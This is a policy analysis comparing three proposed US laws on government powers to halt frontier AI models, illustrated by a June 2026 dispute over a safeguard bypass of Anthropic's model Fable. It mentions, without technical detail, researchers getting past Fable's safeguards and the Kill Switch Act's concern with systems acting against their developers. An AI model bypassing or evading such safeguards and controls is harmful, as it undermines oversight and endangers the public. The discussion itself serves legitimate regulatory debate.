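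Supporters reply that the thresholds spare small companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said it covers "only the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. This is largely true, since only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. This rule burdens Anthropic and OpenAI more than their challengers, which makes it a poor way to protect their lead.

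The reply is weaker in three respects:

- The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act covers every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.
- The bill counts the original training run when a company fine-tunes an existing model. A start-up that adapts a very large open model might therefore find itself covered.
- Anthropic's thresholds join revenue and spending with "or". A start-up that raises billions and spends them on research before it has a product would fall under Anthropic's rules, but only under the lightest tier of the FRONTIER Act.

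Companies can also gain from a weak rule, and safety advocates complained that the leaked bill was too weak. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry", because the judge would have to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on the market. Calvin's point is somewhat overstated, since Commerce would have to prove a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage to get an order. But the bill would not require the judge to give a risk to a million people more weight than a risk to 51. The FRONTIER Act has the reverse gap, since it never requires the Secretary to consider how a halt would affect users.

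Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language for offices that had asked to see it, and left out ideas that were too new to draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company has since promised to rewrite part of the draft, and Cimino admitted that the wording on state law was "not precise enough".

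Anthropic has a legitimate reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department, after one recall without published reasons and a Pentagon punishment that a court found unconstitutional. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's fear of such treatment outweighed its concern for safety. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, argues more generally that a regulated company tends to set standards it can meet. This can happen without bad faith, because a company drafting such a bill will think hardest about the mistakes officials might make against it.

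The evidence on Anthropic's influence is mixed. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) reports that, according to Punchbowl's sources, senators from both parties had put a bill on hold over disagreements with the company. Whether Anthropic wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one, this would show that a developer can hold up a law about itself. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside the company.

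The R Street Institute objected to the June recall on the grounds that controls on software need physical chokepoints and that the government had in effect created licensing. Both objections are relevant to all these powers. The chokepoint objection is weak against a halt that covers every user of a hosted model, but it holds for published weights. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and people knowingly working with it, but not an unconnected person who had already downloaded a copy. The licensing objection fits Amodei's compulsory wait better than the two House bills, under which a developer could release a model without asking anyone.

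### Eight safeguards and their costs

Published criteria reduce the risk that officials will invent a standard for a company they dislike, and they let developers check a model before release. However, some developers will tune a model to pass. The FRONTIER Act may unintentionally discourage publication. Before making a final finding, the Secretary must apply the department's published methods in a technical assessment, but can skip the assessment if the department has published none.

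Outside testing gives officials evidence that doesn't come from the developer or a politician. Amodei conceded in June that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. But testing takes time and money, and a developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one. Anthropic suggested rating evaluators, assigning them at random and paying them from a common fund. The FRONTIER Act could make evaluators too strict, because an evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell below the required standard, unless it had warned of the problem, but would face no similar penalty for a false alarm.

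Narrow triggers guard against political abuse and needless halts but miss dangers that nobody listed. The existing proposals set narrow limits on the size of the harm but are vague about how likely it must be. If a needless halt would do $100 million of damage, stopping a model that might cause $1 billion of harm would be worthwhile if the chance of that harm was above about 9%. For $10 billion of harm, the threshold would be about 1%. "Foreseeable" and "material" could describe either chance. A statute could name a probability, though officials would struggle to estimate one for a new kind of attack.

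Written reasons for a halt order make it harder to hide a political motive and give a court something to review, but they take time to write and can reveal an attack technique. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would receive a description of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would get a copy within three days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and any decision to lift an order, but not provisional orders. In a dispute as short as June's 18 days, the public might therefore hear nothing from the government until it lifted the order. Section 8 does not forbid the developer from publishing the order.

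Automatic expiry protects developers against officials who find it safer to leave an order in place than to lift it. A first order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days at most, and Commerce could not issue another on the same facts. To keep the model offline after that, Commerce would need a final order, which requires a full written finding. A final order would lapse after 90 days, but Commerce could renew it without limit by making a fresh finding each time. A model could therefore be offline for up to 135 days before Commerce had to renew the final order, longer than the 93-day lead of closed models over open ones that Raschka measured. However, a danger may outlast an order that expires. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids that problem by setting no expiry.

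Fast court review is the best protection against retaliation, but the FRONTIER Act provides little of it in the first weeks. No court could review a provisional order, except to hear a claim that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. A developer who accused officials of punishing its speech, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon case, would be challenging the order rather than the law, so it might have to wait. Meanwhile its only hearing would be before someone the Secretary appointed. The leaked bill would require the government to go to a judge first in every case. That would protect developers most but the public least, because few judges can assess a safeguard bypass quickly and an emergency may not leave time for argument.

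None of the three texts in the table requires an exemption for defenders. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary limit an order to particular people, purposes or ways of gaining access, so Commerce could let hospitals or vetted security teams keep using a model after the public lost access. This would reduce the chance that a halt leaves software unrepaired. But officials would decide which organisations benefit, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. The dispute over a South Korean partner in June began with a list of organisations allowed access.

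Graded remedies reduce the damage of a mistaken halt, because officials can order a patch or suspend a few accounts before they cut off every user. Of the proposals, the AI Kill Switch Act lists these remedies in the most detail: slowing, suspending or shutting down a system, disabling one of its abilities, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It also requires the response to be proportionate. Milder measures can fail against a determined attacker. Having more options also makes it harder to tell whether officials treat two companies alike, and an agency may intervene more often if each intervention seems minor.

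The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order made on that ground. But an official could avoid the procedure by citing a different ground, such as the risk that a foreign army would get the model, and using export law instead. An official could also avoid it by claiming a smaller danger. Congress could close this gap by making the procedure cover every restriction based on what a model can do, but that would also remove tools that officials may need for lesser harms.

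### One disputed bypass under three laws

The events of June 2026 can be used to compare how three proposed laws would work. In this scenario, a company tells officials on the evening of 11 June that it has bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replies that weaker public models give the same help, and declines to withdraw Fable. The comparison assumes that each law covers Fable, although the FRONTIER Act would not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it was.

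| | FRONTIER Act | Leaked Anthropic bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could officials stop Fable on 12 June? | Yes | No, but they could petition a judge | Probably not |
| Earliest stop | The same day | When a judge agrees, after days or weeks | After a covered incident |
| First outside review | After a final order, probably in July | Before any stop | After the order, in an appeals court |
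| If the bypass was harmless | Users lose the model for up to 45 days | Fable stays online | Fable stays online |
| If it was dangerous | The public has protection from the first day | Attackers can use it until the ruling | Attackers can use it until they do serious damage, and perhaps afterwards |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could have done almost exactly what he did. He would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent, but the bill sets no minimum time for this, so 90 minutes might have been enough. The order would have had to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, which the June letter didn't do. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 13 June, Commerce would have had to decide by 13 July, and the order would have lapsed by 20 July unless a final one replaced it. Anthropic could also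 have applied to have the order lifted once its new classifier was ready, and Commerce would have had 14 days to answer.

The main issue at the hearing would have been the comparison with rival models. The bill counts only help with weapons "that is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But its exception for public information does not cover information available only from other AI models, which favours the government.

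Under the leaked bill, Fable would have stayed online while Commerce prepared its petition. Commerce would have needed to show a judge an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or mass casualties, and on the public evidence it would probably have failed. Amazon's researchers had obtained a few software flaws and one demonstration, and the outside experts who spoke publicly thought the response excessive. If officials had better evidence that they wanted to keep secret, they would have had to reveal it to the court.

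The AI Kill Switch Act would probably have given officials no grounds for a halt order, because most incidents it covers involve a system acting against its developer's wishes, whereas a person who tricks a model into helping is misusing it. Amazon's work may also have counted as structured testing. An official determined to act could still have argued that a bypassed model was behaving contrary to its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", a phrase in the Act's definition of a loss of control. If that argument had succeeded, the order could have started at once and lasted indefinitely.

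Whether it is better to halt a model first or go to court first depends on how much harm a day of danger does compared with a day of needless halt. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the bypass was dangerous, a judge would have taken 14 days to rule correctly, and a halt would have lasted 18 days, as it did. Halting first would cause an average of 16.2 days of needless halt (90% of 18), while going to court first would cause an average of 1.4 days of danger (10% of 14). Halting first is then better only if a day of danger does more than about 12 times as much harm as a day of needless halt.

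If the first order expired after five days unless government testers confirmed the danger, the average needless halt would fall to 4.5 days, and the ratio to about three. This assumes that testers could reproduce a bypass, try it on rival models and reach the right conclusion within five days. Anthropic's June framework includes a similar option, an emergency order that expires after a set period unless a court upholds it.
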